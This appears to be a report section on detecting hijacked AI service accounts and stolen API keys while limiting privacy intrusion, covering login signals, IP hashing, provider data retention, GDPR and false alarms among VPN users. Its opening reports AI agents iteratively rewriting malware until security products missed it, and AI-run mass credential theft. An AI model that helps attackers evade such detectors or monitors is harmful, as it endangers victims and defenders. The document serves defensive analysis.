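The best evidence that AI helps the attacker comes from malware. Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers may now replace tools faster than defenders can learn to recognize them.

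AI could make it just as easy to imitate each victim individually. A model could read a stolen account's old conversations and write requests in the same style, which would be tedious for a person with hundreds of accounts. AI can also help a thief collect more credentials, and a thief with more accounts can use each one less. In another case from the same report, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

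But GTG-20006 could test its malware repeatedly without losing a victim. A thief usually can't get a copy of an AI provider's detector, and may lose a stolen key with each failed test on the real one. The bank simulations suggest that a thief who practises on a substitute also loses opportunities. In the study by Paladini and colleagues, a thief with limited knowledge of the detector had to discard about nine in ten planned payments.

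An attacker who uses a company's model to plan the evasion also leaves a record of it with that company. Anthropic could describe the group's method because the group used Claude to modify its malware. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would leave no such record.

Defenders can train detectors on AI-generated imitations of customers. They can also use AI to check far more work against customers' past work than investigators could read. In the bank simulation, training on imitations reduced most detectors' losses even when the thief knew every detail of the system, including the new defence.

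AI probably helps the imitator more than the defender with style, timing and software, which were already fairly easy to copy. It probably helps the defender more with recognizing the purpose of the work, because a thief who wants to break into a target still has to do that work under any disguise. Similarly, someone reselling access to a bakery's account can't turn buyers' homework and programming questions into flour orders without ruining the service. No AI provider has published a test of either prediction. A provider could run one by having its own agents simulate stolen-key misuse on test accounts, letting them adapt after each alarm, and measuring how much recall the detector loses and how much work the agents still complete.

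## Decide what data to collect, keep and share

The signals that are hardest for a thief to imitate, such as the kind of work an account does, also tend to reveal the most about honest customers. A provider that wants to catch careful thieves therefore has good reason to read its customers' work, but almost all of those customers will be innocent. If thieves hijack 200 of the invented provider's million organizations in a week, reading everyone's prompts means reading those of about 5,000 honest organizations for each hijacked one.

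### Start with the signals that reveal least

The table lists signals from least to most revealing. The order is a judgment, and the detection figures come from studies described in earlier sections.

| Signal | What it reveals about an innocent customer | Measured gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and request totals | How busy a business is and when it grows | None published for AI services |
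| Names and order of tools | Roughly what kind of job an agent does | Using the order raised a ranking score from 88% to 94% in synthetic tests of prompt injection; not measured for stolen accounts |
| Network and device | Where someone lives, works and travels | Caught 77% of stolen LinkedIn accounts at a 10% false positive rate; not measured for API keys |
| Typing and pointer movements | A bodily habit that a person can't easily change | None published for AI services |
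| Tool arguments, such as file names and commands | Clients, projects and named people | Not measured separately |
| Full prompts and answers | Almost anything, including other people's secrets | Measured for harmful content, but not for work that is unlike the customer's own |

Tool calls have two rows because a note that an agent read some files and uploaded one is far less sensitive than a list of the files. Typing behaviour is the easiest signal to give up because programs that use API keys don't type, and a customer whose typing profile leaks can't change it the way they could change a password.

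A provider can limit the intrusion by examining content only on accounts that a less revealing check has flagged. In the earlier two-stage example, network and volume records flagged 1,160 organizations in a week, so the provider would examine the content of only about one organization in 860. But malware that runs the customer's own tools hardly changes those records, so this approach would usually miss it. To catch it, the provider has to run an automated check on everyone's content, and can then protect privacy only by limiting what it keeps and who can read it.

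### Shorten, hash or delete stored logins

Network addresses are among the most useful and most sensitive login signals. Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono (2023), in *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems*, tested whether a service can store less information about these addresses without weakening detection. They applied a simpler version of the LinkedIn score to 9,555 logins by 780 users of an e-learning site between 2018 and 2020. Most of the users lived in one city, which made it harder to tell a thief with a local network address from a victim.

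Hashing turns an address into a string of fixed length. The same address always produces the same string, so hashing doesn't change the score. But hashing alone protects addresses poorly. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer making a billion guesses a second can try them all in about four seconds. Adding a long secret value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. The service has to use the same salt for everyone because the score compares addresses across users. A thief who steals both the salt and the database can therefore recover every address.

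The Norwegian company in the Telenor study did this. According to Wiefling and colleagues, it worked out each address's network, country, region and city, then replaced the address with a salted hash. The order matters because neighbouring addresses have unrelated hashes, so a detector can't use the hashes to identify addresses on the same network.

Shortening an IP address removes its last few binary digits, or bits, so that neighbouring addresses look the same. In the e-learning data, Wiefling and colleagues found that removing more than three bits either let more simulated attackers through or narrowed the gap between attackers' and owners' scores by more than they would accept. Removing three bits adds little privacy because it groups only eight addresses together. But the researchers' standard was strict. When attackers copied the victim's city and device, the share blocked began to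 fall only after more than 14 bits were removed. A service that can accept slightly worse detection could probably remove more than three bits.

The researchers also tried adding invented logins so that at least k users shared every address. Even at k = 2, this weakened detection of attackers who closely imitated the victim. Reaching k = 6 required 20,120 invented logins, about twice the number of real ones.

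They didn't test early deletion, because their data were too limited. The earlier worked example, which used an invented API key, gives some idea of how much early deletion might weaken detection. With 100 days of history, a call from a new network and a new client scored about 20 times as much as an ordinary call. With only 30 days, each new value gets a probability of 1/40 instead of 1/110, and the same call scores only about three times as much as an ordinary one.

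A provider can avoid most of that loss by deleting the individual records and keeping a count of the days each network appeared, because the score uses only these frequencies. Checks that depend on timing, such as noticing that two copies of a session are active at once, need detailed records, so the provider would also have to keep those for a short time.

Deleting data also leaves less for thieves to steal. Wiefling and colleagues warn of "feature stuffing", in which criminals steal login histories from one service and use them to imitate the same people on others. A provider that kept years of detailed baselines would be storing the data this attack needs.

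### What the providers keep

The terms below apply to business customers. Most come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, OpenAI's developer documentation, and Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules. The first two Microsoft entries describe its 2025 terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud.

| Company | Ordinary terms | Zero or reduced retention | Strongest models |
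|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, unless it needs them longer for enforcement or legal reasons | Stores no content except to comply with the law or combat misuse | Keeps content for at least 30 days, with a temporary exception for eligible businesses |
| OpenAI | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with similar exceptions | Leaves approved customers' content out of those logs | May withdraw this option for particular customers and models |
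| Google Cloud | May keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Customers can request an exemption | Logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days on models it calls "Advanced AI" |
| Microsoft | Could keep prompts for up to 30 days to review abuse | Approved customers could opt out | Claude models on its platform follow Anthropic's terms |

Every company whose current terms appear here makes exceptions to zero data retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. It can also place a customer under "Safety Retention" if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* explains that abuse logging applies only to customers on the standard terms of service.

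Anthropic's data retention rule for its strongest models took effect on June 9, 2026, and now covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

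Another company may hold the evidence. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Amazon as the data processor for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, which means Amazon handles the data on the customer's behalf. If a thief uses a stolen Amazon credential to reach Claude, Anthropic may have to ask Amazon or the customer what the thief did.

These limits don't normally cover usage records, which OpenAI classes in its documentation as "system data", separate from customer content. But a 30-day limit on content can be too short when the provider learns of the theft from the victim. If a thief starts on March 1 and the owner disputes the bill on April 5, the provider may already have deleted the first five days of prompts, which could have shown what the thief was after.

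### Score content without keeping it

A detector can examine a prompt while the model answers it, save the result and discard the text. Some methods need to save very little. The slow alarm described earlier adds up each day's evidence, so it only needs to keep one number per account.

The provider could also save the names of the tools, a fingerprint of the system prompt, or labels such as "scanned an outside network". A label such as "asked about cancer treatment" is sensitive even without the conversation behind it, so the provider should save labels for attacks and kinds of business work, and avoid those that describe people's private lives.

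Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it immediately is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. It adds that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Research supports the first point. For example, Isak and Dressman's running inventory of what an agent had produced caught far more attacks than judging each session alone.

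However, that inventory listed capabilities as present or absent, so the result doesn't show that a provider must keep every prompt for 30 days. A stronger reason to keep full text is that investigators may discover attack methods nobody has listed yet. They can then search stored prompts for earlier uses of a new method, but they can't label prompts that have been deleted. They also need the text to check whether an alarm was right. Anthropic hasn't published how many more hijackings it catches with 30 days of content than with stored labels.

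### Let the customer hold the content

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the data. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to release it broadly in the fall.

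Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide to OpenAI's system, describes how records reach the customer's storage:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where each record is, but no copy of the content.

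Automated checks can compare related records. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer investigates using its own information and can choose to share some of it to appeal.

Anthropic's version checks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, among other misuse, and sends its flags to the customer. This suits hijacking well because the victim wants to know, and its staff can tell at once whether a scan of a French retailer was part of their job. A dishonest customer would ignore a flag about its own misuse.

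The customer has to do more work in return. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team must staff the queue of alerts. The customer also pays its cloud company to store and move the data. A small business with no security team might leave an alert unread for days.

If the customer controls where the records are stored, a thief with an administrator's login might delete them, so the provider should treat missing records as a warning. Separate storage may also make it harder to compare content across customers, which matters when one thief uses many accounts. Neither company has published how much its system improves or weakens detection compared with storing the content itself.

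### What European privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including employees who use a company's account. Wiefling and colleagues conclude that both the data used to score a login's risk and the score itself are personal data under the GDPR. People can therefore ask for a copy of what the service holds about them.

The GDPR lets a provider process personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest" if the data are necessary for that interest and the person's rights don't outweigh it. The regulation's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as possible interests, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. The missing detection figures therefore matter legally too, because a provider has a weaker argument for keeping prompts if it can't show that they catch thieves whom usage records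 miss.

Consent would also be a poor basis for hijack detection, because a thief with the owner's login could withdraw it. Deletion requests cause a similar problem. Wiefling and colleagues note that deleting users' login history may remove their protection, so a provider should require strong proof of identity for such a request and explain the consequence.

Three other rules are particularly relevant:

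- **Automated decisions.** People have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a computer if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then normally ask for human review and contest the result. A request for a passkey is probably too minor to count. Permanently closing an account that a freelancer needs for work might well count.
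- **Biometric data.** The GDPR's definition includes behavioural characteristics, so typing rhythm can qualify when a service uses it to identify someone. The service would then need explicit consent or another special exception, and a legitimate interest alone wouldn't be enough.
- **Sharing between companies.** Both the sender and the receiver need a legal basis, and the receiver can't reuse the data for an unrelated purpose such as marketing. Information about suspected crimes can be subject to further restrictions.

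Employees who review suspensions have to judge each case themselves. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider probably can't avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an employee approve the suspension of every account the detector flags. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions and biometric data, so a provider needs to check which version is in force.

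The Commission's 2023 draft of the Payment Services Regulation offers a possible model for sharing. It would let payment companies exchange a suspicious payee's account identifier once at least two customers of the same company had reported it, but a company couldn't end a customer's contract because of the exchange. AI providers could similarly share a server's address after two confirmed thefts and use it to start an investigation, not to ban anyone automatically. OpenAI already tells users in its *Europe privacy policy* that it receives data from security partners and uses location to detect unusual logins.

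### Reduce what people have to read

Automated summaries let staff study misuse without reading every conversation. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, extracts the general subject of each conversation, groups similar ones and describes each group without including identifying details. These descriptions could reveal that many accounts have started sending the same unusual instructions, but they can't show whether someone else is using a particular customer's API key.

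The hierarchical summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe can do that because they usually cover one user at a time. They are also more intrusive, since a one-page summary of everything a person did last month may reveal more than the logs, which few people would have the patience to read. It would be better to ask the summarizing model to describe only work that is new to the account, and to leave out names unless an investigator needs them.

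Scoring requests on the customer's device would keep the data away from the provider, but Wiefling and colleagues reject this for login checks because an attacker can fake information that comes from the device. A thief with a stolen key makes calls from their own device, so they can report a low score. A company could score requests on its own server, but the thief would bypass it by sending requests directly to the provider.

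Confidential computing may be more useful. A protected area of a processor decrypts the content, runs the safety check and releases only the resulting category. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running there. Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, if nobody at the provider can see the content, nobody there can tell an innocent customer why the detector was wrong. The software also has to be verified again after each update, since a changed program could release more than the category.

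Two companies can also use private set intersection to find which suspicious items appear on both their lists without revealing the items that don't match. This works well for leaked API keys, which are too long to guess. It protects network addresses less well, because a dishonest participant could submit every possible address and learn the other company's whole list. Limiting the number of items each company may submit would reduce that risk. The method finds only exact matches, so it misses a thief who changes servers.

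Access logs discourage staff from browsing customers' conversations out of curiosity, especially if staff can't alter the logs. They don't prevent unnecessary searches that a manager has approved. To prevent those, someone outside the investigation needs to check a sample of searches and ask whether less data would have been enough.

### What Anthropic's investigators saw

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that such inspection can uncover misuse but also expose sensitive information. Chinese AI companies had been sending their own users' conversations to Claude through proxy services. These conversations contained names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive information from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of them had reached the companies through routing services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use.

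Some of the material was extremely sensitive. An engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model revealed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Another user, who Anthropic thinks is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

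The strongest reason to inspect content is that the people affected couldn't have discovered the problem themselves. The engineer had no way of knowing that the requests went to Claude. Without looking at content, Anthropic might have recognized a network of proxy accounts but not learned that real people's conversations were passing through it. Working credentials also make inspection urgent, because their owners can replace them if someone warns them. The report doesn't mention whether Anthropic warned these owners.

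The objection is that Anthropic's investigators read the work of people who had never chosen to deal with the company, then drew conclusions about their employers and governments. In a separate search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report also suggests that what AI companies see of real-world use can support policy and law enforcement. A customer who accepts monitoring for stolen keys may not expect the provider to use the same logs to learn about a foreign research program.

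Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different steps of an investigation. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify proxy accounts, so it may not need to read many conversations to find them. Working out who runs the proxies can require reading conversations, and investigators have a much better reason to do that once they have good evidence of a proxy. Searching for national research priorities is a different purpose and should need separate approval. The report gives no count of the innocent people whose conversations staff read, so outsiders can't judge whether investigators read more than they had to.

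Investigations of hijacked accounts need a further limit on what investigators read, because the same log contains both the owner's and the hijacker's requests. If the two use different networks, investigators can start with requests from the unfamiliar network and leave the owner's unread. They should also delete stolen data once they no longer need it as evidence. The activist who took 140,000 records from a political campaign platform may have passed some of them through the model, and a provider that kept those prompts would hold another copy of people's political opinions.

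### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector can have a low average false positive rate but a high rate for a few groups. Suppose 5% of the invented provider's customers connect through a VPN, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them in a week, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. Hijackings are equally common in both groups, and the detector catches 80% of them.

| | VPN users | Everyone else |
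|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Hijacked | 10 | 190 |
| Hijackings caught | 8 | 152 |
| False alarms | 500 | 475 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 24% |

The overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%, but VPN users get more than half of the false alarms. An alarm on a VPN user's account is also much less likely to be correct. If the provider suspended every account above the same raw score, it would treat weak evidence against VPN users as strong.

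Someone who always uses the same VPN should cause few false alarms after a while, because the VPN becomes part of the baseline. Travelers have less regular habits, and an occasional VPN user may seem to be in a different country each time. The Telenor study found a similar problem with people who seldom log in. Checks of typing or pointer movements could also misjudge people who use assistive software or whose movements change because of illness.

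The provider can measure false alarms for such groups and give their unusual signals less weight. It would then miss more hijackings, since thieves use VPNs too. If the provider stopped counting a new VPN as suspicious, recall might fall from 80% to 60% among VPN users. At the invented provider, that would mean two more missed hijackings a week, which might be acceptable if the change prevented 400 false alarms. The provider might avoid losing any recall by using a gentler response instead, such as asking for a passkey.

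Identity checks can also affect groups unequally. Anthropic's systems can trigger an identity check after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. A customer visiting China could face the same check as a reseller's buyer. The check is also a poor test for a stolen API key, because it shows who the owner is but not who has been using the key.

A customer who loses access by mistake needs to know roughly what the provider saw, such as "calls from a new network followed by scans of outside systems". The provider should send this explanation to a contact it had on file before the suspicious activity, because precise details would also help a thief. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal and be able to restore the customer's usual programs under a spending cap while the case is open. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists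 milder steps before suspension for its Gemini API, including contacting the customer and temporarily limiting usage.

Zero data retention can make an appeal harder to decide, because the provider may have only a score and a category, and the customer may have kept no record of its own prompts. A business with zero retention should keep its own logs for at least as long as an appeal might take. The provider should treat missing content as a gap in the evidence and not count it against the customer.

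Figures on successful appeals would be more useful if providers separated suspected hijackings from other bans and broke the results down by group. Providers already have the network data to identify VPN users and travelers. Measuring differences by disability or ethnicity would mean collecting more sensitive information, so a voluntary survey of people who have faced a check or suspension would be safer than adding those details to every account.
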